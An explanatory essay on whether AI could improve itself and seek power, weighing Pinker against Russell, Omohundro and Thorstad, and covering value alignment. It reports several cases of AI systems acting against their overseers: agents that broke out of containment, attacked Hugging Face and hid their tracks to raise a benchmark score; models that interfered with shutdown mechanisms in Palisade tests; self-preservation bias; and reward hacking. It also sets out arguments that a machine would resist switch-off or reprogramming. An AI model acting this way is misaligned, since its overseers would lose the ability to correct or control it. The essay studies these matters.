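Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who helped set up two organisations that study existential risk, was more worried. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, called AI a "meta-technology", meaning one that can develop further technologies, either with people or perhaps by itself.

The first possibility is a problem for Dietterich, who assumed that a machine would carry out the fourth step. If an AI designs a better AI, and a company then trains it and gives it a data centre, the cycle continues even though no machine has given its successor anything. People could stop the cycle at any stage, but only if they understood what they were approving.

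Tallinn wanted AI researchers to investigate the risks of their work, as Manhattan Project scientists did when they examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction that burned up the atmosphere. The physicists had an easier job, though, because they could calculate how the reaction would behave. Tallinn himself thought people have rather poor intuitions about non-human minds.

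In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Joscha Bach (2015), a cognitive scientist at the MIT Media Lab, expected AI to replace many kinds of worker, including AI programmers, at which point it could become "self-perfecting". He thought narrower systems would come first and give us time to adapt, and did not expect the change to be instant. But people might not stop developing AI, in his account, because general machines would be fairly cheap once they were feasible, and every large company and government would have to build and use them or be "threatened with extinction".

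If Bach is right, it hardly matters that a limit is technically easy to set. A company whose best AI researcher is a machine may lose to a competitor if it gives that machine a small budget and the competitor doesn't limit its own, whereas an engineer who does the same to a test program loses little.

### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work in the first three of Dietterich's steps on AI itself. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the systems but also have the only detailed records of how their own researchers use them.

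Machines can run experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a project in which agents running on its model Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. AI research needs only computers, not equipment like the Large Hadron Collider, which Dietterich had given as an example of what experiments require.

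Simplifying discoveries are harder to judge. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. On average, they made it about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But a machine that runs 52 times faster can handle fewer than six additional decisions in the 2ⁿ problem, so this is not yet the kind of shortcut Dietterich had in mind. OpenAI's published new results on old problems in complexity theory are closer to it.

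Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May. By August it was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

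OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), show uneven performance. Agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

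The fourth step has been only partly reached. Agents start other agents and assign them work, and by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own. But an agent that runs on an existing model is not an improved offspring. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such an AI is not inevitable.

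Anthropic nevertheless argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned which problems are worth working on, because choosing them is a single-digit percentage of the work. But the work left to people would limit the speedup. If people have to do 5 of every 100 hours of work, and machines do the other 95 instantly, research goes at most 20 times faster. Twenty years of progress in one year would be alarming, but Good's runaway process would also require the human share to keep shrinking.

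There are early signs that AI might be able to improve itself. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. The test favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly and had another copy of Claude do the judging, but this less easily explains the improvement between the two models.

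### Whether the limits were easy to keep

Dietterich's confidence about limits has not held up well. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided closed environments for training. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. These were the same agents that attacked Hugging Face. They took access that nobody had given them, without needing to persuade anyone, though they were not trying to build successors. It was still easy to set a limit but hard to enforce it against a system that looks for ways round it, a problem engineers seldom have when they test a new device.

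People found the breach and could still switch the service off, which counts in Dietterich's favour. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents could have stopped them.

Ordinary business decisions can also weaken limits on resources. On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used to train and test Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Moving it is sensible if Astra is the only danger, but does little to slow AI research as a whole. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of progress should cover what happens to computing power freed by new controls.

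AI companies' own requests for a slowdown suggest that Bach was right about competition. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). That same weekend, OpenAI published its report on how much faster its research was going. A company that could slow down alone without much harm to itself would have less reason to ask its rivals to join in. Whether holding back would ruin a company, as Bach predicted, is still unknown, because a two-week pause in part of one company's training is much too short to show this.

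## Whether an intelligent machine would seek power

A machine could become far more capable than people and still be harmless, if it had no reason to use its abilities against them. Steven Pinker thought that the people who feared AI had taken such a reason for granted. He argued against them in a comment on Lanier's talk and again in his answer to the 2015 question. His argument goes roughly like this:

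1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of reaching a goal.
2. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else, because being smart is not the same as wanting something.
3. The human wish to dominate comes from natural selection, which shaped it in one species of primate.
4. Engineers, not natural selection, give a machine its goals.
5. So a machine could be far more intelligent than people without wanting to dominate them.

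Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many of them never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

He also wrote that engineers will build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and cars, and that they need no new moral philosophy to do it. He argued that progress is slow enough for people to correct mistakes as they go, "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Here he was answering a different worry, that a machine might pursue one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, so effectively that it would violate the others, such as human safety.

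The five steps seem sound, but they show only that a clever machine need not want power. Pinker's critics agreed, but they thought a machine might seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. In MIRI's reply to the 2014 exchange, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he was glad Pinker agreed with the thesis. Pinker accepted the comparison in a podcast debate with Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He called the thesis a fancy name for a distinction drawn by the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason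 can't choose its own goals.

The thesis gives no support to optimists or pessimists, because it implies that intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

On the podcast, Pinker argued that reasoning creatures who need each other are pushed towards something like the Golden Rule. His reasoning was that once my interests depend on how you treat me, I have to persuade you, and I can't persuade you that only my interests count. This is a respectable argument about people, but it is much weaker for a machine that can get what it needs without our cooperation. A machine could also recite the argument without acting on it.

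### Different goals, same means

The reply to Pinker rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described the idea in 2008. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) wrote that most systems will better meet their goals by preventing people from turning them off, acquiring more computing power, copying themselves and getting more money. He called these subgoals "rational drives" and expected machines to pursue them in harmful ways unless people carefully designed the machines to share human values.

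Contributors to the 2015 question did not see each other's answers before submitting their own, according to Omohundro's blog post *Edge Essay* (2015). The essay was therefore not a reply to Pinker's, although it reads like one.

Muehlhauser answered Pinker directly in November 2014. He agreed that a superhuman AI would not be a megalomaniac and called the idea anthropomorphism. His example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning all available resources into computers. It would also benefit from removing anything that might interrupt the calculation, including people, since they can build nuclear bombs and rival AIs. Russell's comment on Edge that month made the same point about any sufficiently capable system.

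Russell later made this point with a joke about a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, and that there is a 10 per cent chance somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 85.5 per cent (0.9 × 0.95) if it leaves the switch alone and 95 per cent if it disables the switch first. A robot that scores plans only by the chance of getting the coffee will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or interest in power.

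By 2020, Pinker had replied that not every complex system works to preserve itself. His iPhone, he said, does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony.

He is right about that, but the examples don't weaken the argument much. The phone doesn't plan, so it can't work out that staying dry would help it do anything. The bee gives up its life for the colony, and a planning machine would also destroy itself if that were the best way to reach its goal. Instrumental convergence only requires that survival be useful for most goals in most situations, and Omohundro had written "most systems", not "all".

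### What the objective leaves out

In the same comment Russell gave a second reason for concern, which doesn't depend on the machine protecting itself. If a machine optimises a set of variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

Suppose a machine runs a factory and has 100 units of energy to divide between output, x, and ventilation, v. Its objective is to maximize 3x, so it sets x to 100 and v to 0, and scores 300. But people in the factory also need air, and their real score is 3x + 30√v. (The square root makes the first units of ventilation matter most.) Moving a unit of energy from ventilation to output always adds 3 points for output, but loses people about 15/√v points for ventilation. The gain and the loss are equal when √v is 5, so the best split for people is x = 75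 and v = 25, which gives them a score of 375.

| Output x | Ventilation v | Machine's score, 3x | People's score, 3x + 30√v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 362 |
| 75 | 25 | 225 | 375 |
| 90 | 10 | 270 | 365 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the factory starts with an even split, the machine's first changes benefit everyone. Even when ventilation has fallen to 10, people are slightly better off than at the start. Anyone who judged the objective by its early results would approve of it. The formula also overstates how well off people are in the last row, since 300 points are of little use to them if they can't breathe.

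Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved general versions of Russell's point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, a robot's objective rewards only some of them, and all the features compete for limited resources. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up, as long as a neglected feature can fall far enough.

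The machine would have no reason to cut ventilation if ventilation did not compete for resources such as energy, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always".

Their example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two, which are easier to measure. The total benefit rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two features the designers pick.

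### Whether sensible engineers would make the mistake

Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argued that nobody competent would build such a machine and called the stories about paperclips and flooded towns "self-refuting". The stories depend on people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also depend on an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too dim to understand what its makers meant. Intelligence, he wrote, consists of balancing conflicting goals and working out what people intend by their words.

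Pinker's last point is hard to reconcile with the start of his argument. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine can understand what its makers intended and still pursue the objective they gave it, even if it differs. Russell complained on the podcast that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we want.

Pinker also objected that real products serve many goals. A car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell replied that this was irrelevant, because a machine with a thousand goals still has to rank possible futures, and that ranking works as a single objective. In the factory, the engineers could add ventilation to the objective, and the machine would balance it correctly against output. But if they forgot to include lighting, the machine would leave the factory dark. Russell's example of an easily forgotten value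 was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

Both men accepted that engineers should test systems first. Russell thought testing would not be enough, and cited Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with a fault in its arithmetic despite extensive testing. He also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, who told him that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about the click-through rate, the share of people who click on what they see, LeCun said Facebook had stopped optimising for it years before because it was the wrong objective.

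The story supports Pinker's view as well as Russell's. Clever engineers deployed a wrong objective to an enormous number of people, but then they noticed and changed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics also gives Pinker some support, because it shows that a person can end up better off by regularly updating the robot's objective in response to how it is currently using resources. But the robot in their model simply adopts each new objective.

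### Whether a machine would let us reprogram it

Kevin Kelly relied on that kind of cooperation. In his post on The Technium, he called the matter an engineering problem. If AIs make decisions we don't approve of, he argued, we'll change their algorithms, as we keep correcting people. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Muehlhauser cited Knight Capital as a counterexample, a trading firm whose automated trading algorithms nearly bankrupted it faster than any human could react.

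Kelly thought it very unlikely that an AI would lock people out of its program. He wrote that no engineer would want to build a machine that nobody could alter, and that it was "unclear how an unalterable program is an advantage to an AI". In his view, the AI might just as well decide to let anyone change its program.

Muehlhauser replied that keeping its goals has an obvious advantage for an agent, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. A paperclip machine, for example, ranks futures by the number of paperclips in them. If people reprogram it to make staples, there will be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Kelly came close to this point when he observed that people can't easily rewrite their own basic drives and suggested that the ability to do so had been a disadvantage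 in evolution.

A machine with a reason to resist reprogramming may still cooperate. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 more paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it cooperates, people will let it finish a batch of 100 first. If it resists and fails, it makes none. Resistance is worth more only when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Below that, the machine behaves just like one that has no objection to reprogramming. Kelly could therefore be right about every early AI but wrong about a later one that has the same goal and a better chance of resisting successfully.

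In a footnote, Muehlhauser allowed one exception. A machine might accept a change if it strongly trusted the person making it to do a better job than it could. He did not expect a superhuman machine to trust people that much. Russell's remedy, value alignment, is partly an attempt to give such a machine a reason to trust them.

### Leeway, organisations and freedom

Three other answers to the 2015 question bear on where a machine's dangerous goals would come from.

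The roboticist Josh Bongard (2015), in *Manipulators and Manipulanda*, thought the ethics were straightforward and that the danger of thinking machines "will correlate exactly with how much leeway we give them". In his view, a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt would be useful but dull, and would probably destroy more jobs than it created. A machine told to educate a displaced worker would create jobs. A machine told to survive, reproduce and improve would teach us the most about other ways of thinking, but we would probably have very little time to learn from it.

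Bongard expected researchers to discover how to build all three machines, and thought we could choose which to build. However, all three of his instructions end with the words "the best way possible", so the machines are equally free to choose their means. If Omohundro is right, a clever enough widget machine would adopt survival as a subgoal without being told to. Bongard's rule still makes sense as practical advice, since a machine that can only move one arm over one belt can do little to ensure its survival.

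Hillis expected thinking machines to be "hungry for power", and he doubted that we could fully control whether they were. His evidence was governments and corporations, which he saw as a bit like thinking machines. We designed them to serve us, but we did so imperfectly, and they developed goals of their own. No intelligent chief executive, he wrote, believes that the company efficiently serves its shareholders. Yet these organisations feed seven billion people, even though we no longer fully understand or control them. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so".

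Russell took up this comparison in 2020. He credited Hillis with the idea that the fossil fuel industry already behaves like a superintelligent machine with a bad objective, and said it had outwitted the rest of us for a century. Pinker offered what he called a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. But damage that nobody pays for is what Russell meant by a variable missing from the objective. The comparison has a different weakness. People run companies, and employees can refuse orders or talk to journalists. Companies also move slowly enough for courts and voters to catch up eventually.

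The most hopeful answer came from the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. He argued in Edge's *Engines Of Freedom* that intelligent behaviour may come from a drive to keep as many futures open as possible. A robot that picks up a tool can reach more futures than it could without one. He thought machines like this would be kind to us, for these reasons:

- They would need to understand our feelings in order to get our help.
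- Destructive acts are hard to reverse, and so they reduce future freedom.
- A machine that treats weaker minds well makes it more likely that it lives in a universe where stronger minds will treat it well.

Wissner-Gross's starting point is almost the same as Omohundro's, since a machine that tries to keep its options open has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Whether it would be kind to people depends on whether they add to its options or reduce them. Felling a forest is hard to reverse, but people do it because they can do more with the land afterwards. The hope about stronger minds has a similar problem, because a machine's kindness to us would not cause other minds to be kind. Wissner-Gross seems to have had some doubts himself, since he suggested that, for safety, machines be built to maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own.

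### Whether useful things get pursued

Philosophers have since gone through the argument more carefully, and some think it moves too fast. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
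3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for an existential risk needs the last claim, but most of the argument is about the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, anyone making the case for an existential risk has to show that machines would care so little about us that they would accept the loss of humanity's future to achieve their goals.

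Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021 and use a counting argument. In a much simplified version, a machine can end up in one of four states. It is off in one of them, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. If we know nothing about its goals, each state is equally likely to be the one that best meets them. There is therefore a three in four chance that staying on serves its goals best.

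Thorstad answers with a trap he calls Dreamland. He replaces the "off" state with a closed set of harmless states, in which the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If ten of the thirteen states the machine can reach are in Dreamland, the same reasoning implies that it will choose to count sheep about 77 per cent of the time. Either this is a very easy way to make AI safe, or we can predict little about what a machine will do by counting states. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then its choice depends on its values, which nobody assigns at random.

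Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument but finds a limit to it. Suppose a machine faces four possible outcomes and has two options. Option A lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half and leaves the other three at one sixth each. If three of the outcomes meet the machine's goals, it should choose A, which guarantees one of them, while B would give it only a five in six chance. If only one outcome meets its goals, it should choose B, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three. Neither option simply gives more power, so we can't predict the choice without knowing the machine's goals.

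This uncertainty mostly disappears when a machine could gain enough power. Nearly absolute power would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked, so most goals would give it a reason to seek that power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about machines with a good chance of taking control, and much less informative about machines in a crowded world where seizing power is risky.

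His proofs assume that the machine maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption. He thinks that a language model on its own isn't much like an agent, but developers can make one behave like an agent by putting it inside a system that plans and acts. Pinker's argument is strongest here. On the podcast he said that money was not going into "super-optimizers", and that engineers should build tools for specific problems instead. He agreed with Russell that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace.

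### What language models have done

Thorstad thinks language models make the old stories less plausible, because these models understand human values much better than earlier programs did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario Russell invented. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a model would not misread the instruction, but weaker evidence about what it would do during a long task, when nobody is asking it about ethics.

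Palisade, a research group, tested that more directly by giving tool-using models a task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some of them interfered with the mechanism to finish the task, much like Russell's coffee robot. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance reached 97 per cent even under explicit instructions not to interfere. That is the highest rate, not a typical one, but it is hard to reconcile with Pinker's view that intelligence includes understanding instructions and that this solves the problem.

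The same paper describes a test in which a model judges whether new software should replace old software. The model is the old software in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The testers infer a bias towards self-preservation when a model invents drawbacks to switching when it is the old software but dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the replacement. The design is clever because the facts are the same in both versions and only the model's interest in the outcome changes.

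Other results fit the theory less well. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions a study by Potter and colleagues of models acting to preserve another model. Saving a different model doesn't obviously help with a task, so the behaviour may have another cause, such as imitation of human loyalty. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger one for avoiding shutdown, although that training is supposed to make them more helpful.

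In the paper's own experiment, a very small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention. This is fair, but Russell's argument doesn't need a motive in any deep sense. It matters more whether the model would find new ways to stay on in situations it had never encountered. A habit of picking one word can't show that, though the tests with tools come closer.

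A machine could also end up seeking power without reasoning about survival. Training might reward a useful means until the machine values it as an end. Thorstad describes a simple program that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how a small reward for the means can keep a machine from reaching its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the machine must then wait 100 steps before trying again, so it averages about 10 points a step. If the designers also give it 50 points, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, for each step spent on the means, it will keep collecting those points and never reach the goal. (The 1,000 points and the 100 steps are invented, but the ratio of a twentieth comes from the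 paper.) If the means were money or computing power, the machine would gather them for their own sake.

Thorstad replies that the program with the keys was very simple, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a system that can explain a mistake can still make it, just as many people can explain why they should save for retirement and still don't.

### Small errors and large ones

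The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are the best evidence so far of power-seeking outside deliberate shutdown tests. They broke out and covered their tracks to get a higher benchmark score. Access and concealment are useful for many goals, and the agents sought both without being given an alpha-male psychology. In 2019 Pinker could still write that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", but the attack makes that claim harder to make.

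In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that capable agents will pursue some kinds of power, but not the claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, since nothing suggests that the agents were pursuing more than a better score. It also counts against Pinker's confidence that engineers don't need warnings about giving a powerful optimiser a single goal. OpenAI's engineers are among the most experienced in the world, and they gave the agents one number to maximise. As Pinker would have predicted, they took the precaution of putting the agents in containers, but it failed.

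Omohundro had worried about this kind of failure. He thought powerful AIs could be controlled, because they have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. He wrote that even a computer the size of the universe could not have found a well-chosen 500-bit key in the time since the Big Bang. But he called the computer systems of 2015 "woefully inadequate" and wanted software that people could prove secure.

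People discovered the breach and strengthened their defences, which is the kind of correction Pinker expected. Russell expected something similar, saying in 2020 that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because we would probably get early warnings and could then restrict further development. Their forecasts were therefore closer than their arguments. Russell thought the warnings would help only if people had already discussed how things could go wrong, while Pinker thought extreme scenarios were a poor guide to ordinary safety work.

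Pinker's best evidence is the history of other machines. He wrote in 2019 that rates of death from accidents at work, at home and on the road had fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. There is no reason to think that AI companies can't learn in the same way from agents that cheat on benchmarks. But the method needs many accidents that are small enough to survive and visible enough to count, like table saw injuries, and it works for AI only as long as the machines' mistakes stay that way. A machine that behaved well until it could get away with misbehaving would not provide the statistics.

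## Value alignment as the proposed remedy

Pinker and Russell agreed that machines get their goals from engineers, and Russell concluded that AI researchers should treat those goals as part of their job. In his answer to the 2015 question on Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine gets better at making decisions as it comes closer to maximizing its expected utility, whatever its utility function rewards, but it makes better decisions only if that function also reflects what people value. Russell called the decisions of Bostrom's paperclip machine "just plain dumb", even though the machine is superb at making them.

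Russell blamed the assumption, common to AI, economics, statistics and operations research, that somebody else supplies the utility function. If the outcome is terrible, researchers say the decisions were great and the function was wrong, which isn't the system's fault. He replied that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

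He therefore wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence. He thought this would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector". He saw a need for the change even without superintelligence, because household robots and self-driving cars would also have to share many human values.

### How the phrase spread

Russell had already written about "the value alignment problem" in his comment on Edge in November 2014. On 8 December, CSER, a Cambridge research centre that he advised, repeated his words "provably aligned with human values" in a notice titled *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

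Shapiro and Schachter (2002) had already used the phrase "value alignment" in *User-agent value alignment*, applying it to a person who delegates work to a machine with different values. The paper drew little notice, with 18 citations according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum discussion. The discussion traces the later term "AI alignment" to Russell's 2014 comment, by way of MIRI.

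MIRI may not have got the word from the comment. In another forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested it to them in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that learning values was the whole problem. Someone else in the thread asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name.

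In December 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) described "value alignment" as a phrase that often pops up in discussions of AI safety. The Edge texts probably helped spread the phrase by presenting it to a wide audience under a famous researcher's name. But the term "AI alignment" took off in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum adopted it, and by then Russell preferred other names, such as "provably beneficial AI".

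### Learning values from behaviour

Russell suggested that machines could learn human values through a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores situations, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse method starts with the behaviour:

1. Observe what a person does in each situation.
2. Work out what would probably have followed if the person had acted differently.
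3. Find a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores at least as well as any alternative.

Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the central condition, which in slightly simpler notation is

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a

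R lists the reward for each situation. P contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another if the person behaves as observed, and Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities if the person does a instead. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. I is the matrix version of the number 1. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards that the person can expect from each situation onwards. The condition requires that doing a once, and then going back to the usual behaviour, is never better than keeping to the usual behaviour.

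Suppose a robot watches its owner, who could have tea at once, wait one step for coffee. If a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much, waiting maximizes the owner's reward only if 0.9 × coffee ≥ tea. The rewards in the table are invented.

| Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Value of waiting for coffee | Value of tea now | Fits the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
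| 10 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The last row fits because 0 is at least as large as 0. In the general condition, too, a reward of zero everywhere makes the left side zero for every action, so any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing.

Watching people in different circumstances helps narrow down their rewards. If coffee takes two steps and the owner now chooses tea, tea must be worth at least 0.81 (0.9²) times as much as coffee. With coffee at 10, tea is now between 8.1 and 9, which rules out the first row of the table. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can choose the circumstances needs only a small number of such experiments to learn as much as behaviour can reveal. But no number of experiments can rule out that both rewards are zero, or distinguish rewards of 10 and 8.5 from rewards of 100 and 85. Amin and Singh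 compare the choice of scale to the choice between dollars and cents.

Russell also used drinks as his example. A robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all of them. Each robot learns how to act so that people get what they value, without coming to want a drink itself.

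### Five reasons for optimism

Russell did not expect this to be easy. People are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and values vary from place to place. He added that nobody yet understood how far a more capable machine would magnify a small error in its values. But he gave five reasons for optimism:

1. There is plenty of data about what people do and what they think of each other's actions.
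2. Machines can share what they learn, to the extent that people share values.
3. Companies have strong economic incentives to solve the problem.
4. Learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
5. A cautious machine that considers a very wide range of possible human values should consult people before doing anything serious.

More data about the owner's behaviour may not show what he wants. If he drinks coffee every morning, he may love it, or he may be trying to give it up and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. A robot that assumed the owner hates coffee and always chooses what he likes least would correctly predict that he drinks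 it every morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists can't reject such a theory on the usual ground that it is needlessly complicated, because a program that describes a sensible person needs only a short addition to reverse both the person's goals and planning. To choose between the two descriptions, the robot needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values, which it can't get from observation alone.

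Russell could answer that the data include people's attitudes, and an owner who complains about his coffee habit gives the robot a clue. The robot then has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people often agree on who is being irrational. Their result therefore doesn't seriously hinder building a useful robot, but engineers have to supply some assumptions.

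It also counts against Russell's claim that values are no harder to learn than other facts. A robot that is wrong about the boiling point of water will find out when it boils some, but watching the owner won't show it which of the two theories is right, because both predict the same behaviour. However, language models have learned a great deal about what people value just by learning to predict text. Russell may therefore have been right about how hard values are to learn, though getting a machine to act on what it has learned is a separate problem.

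Machines can share what they learn, but they can share mistakes just as easily. The incentives have also turned out to be real, and AI companies now employ teams to work on alignment. But a company has most reason to satisfy its customers. The first three meanings of the term in *Value Alignment*, a Stanford lecture (Hu, 2026), are doing what the user intends, what the user prefers and what would be best for the user. Hu then points out that these leave out people other than the user.

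Caution is the most promising of the five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is considering throwing away some old papers. Throwing them away gains 10 points if the owner doesn't want them and loses 50 if he does, and asking him first loses 1. If the robot estimates a 10 per cent chance that he wants them, throwing them away gains 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) and asking first gains 8 (0.9 × 10 − 1), so it asks. It stops asking once its estimate falls below 2 per cent, even if that estimate is wrong. This is why Russell wanted the machine to start with very broad assumptions about what people might value.

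Researchers have tried a version of this on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a method called inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward function its designers wrote only as evidence of what they wanted. In experiments, cautious planning with this method reduced undesirable behaviour.

None of the five reasons covers people who want different things. Suppose two housemates share one pot, and Anna prefers coffee while Ben prefers tea. If the robot gives each of them 1 point for their favourite drink and 0 for the other, the drinks tie. If it gives Anna 3 points for coffee instead, coffee wins. But 3 and 0 fit Anna's behaviour exactly as well as 1 and 0. The choice of scale, which didn't matter with one person, now determines which drink they get. The robot can't learn the right scale by watching, so somebody has to decide how to weigh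 Anna's wishes against Ben's.

### Hume's gap and the value loading problem

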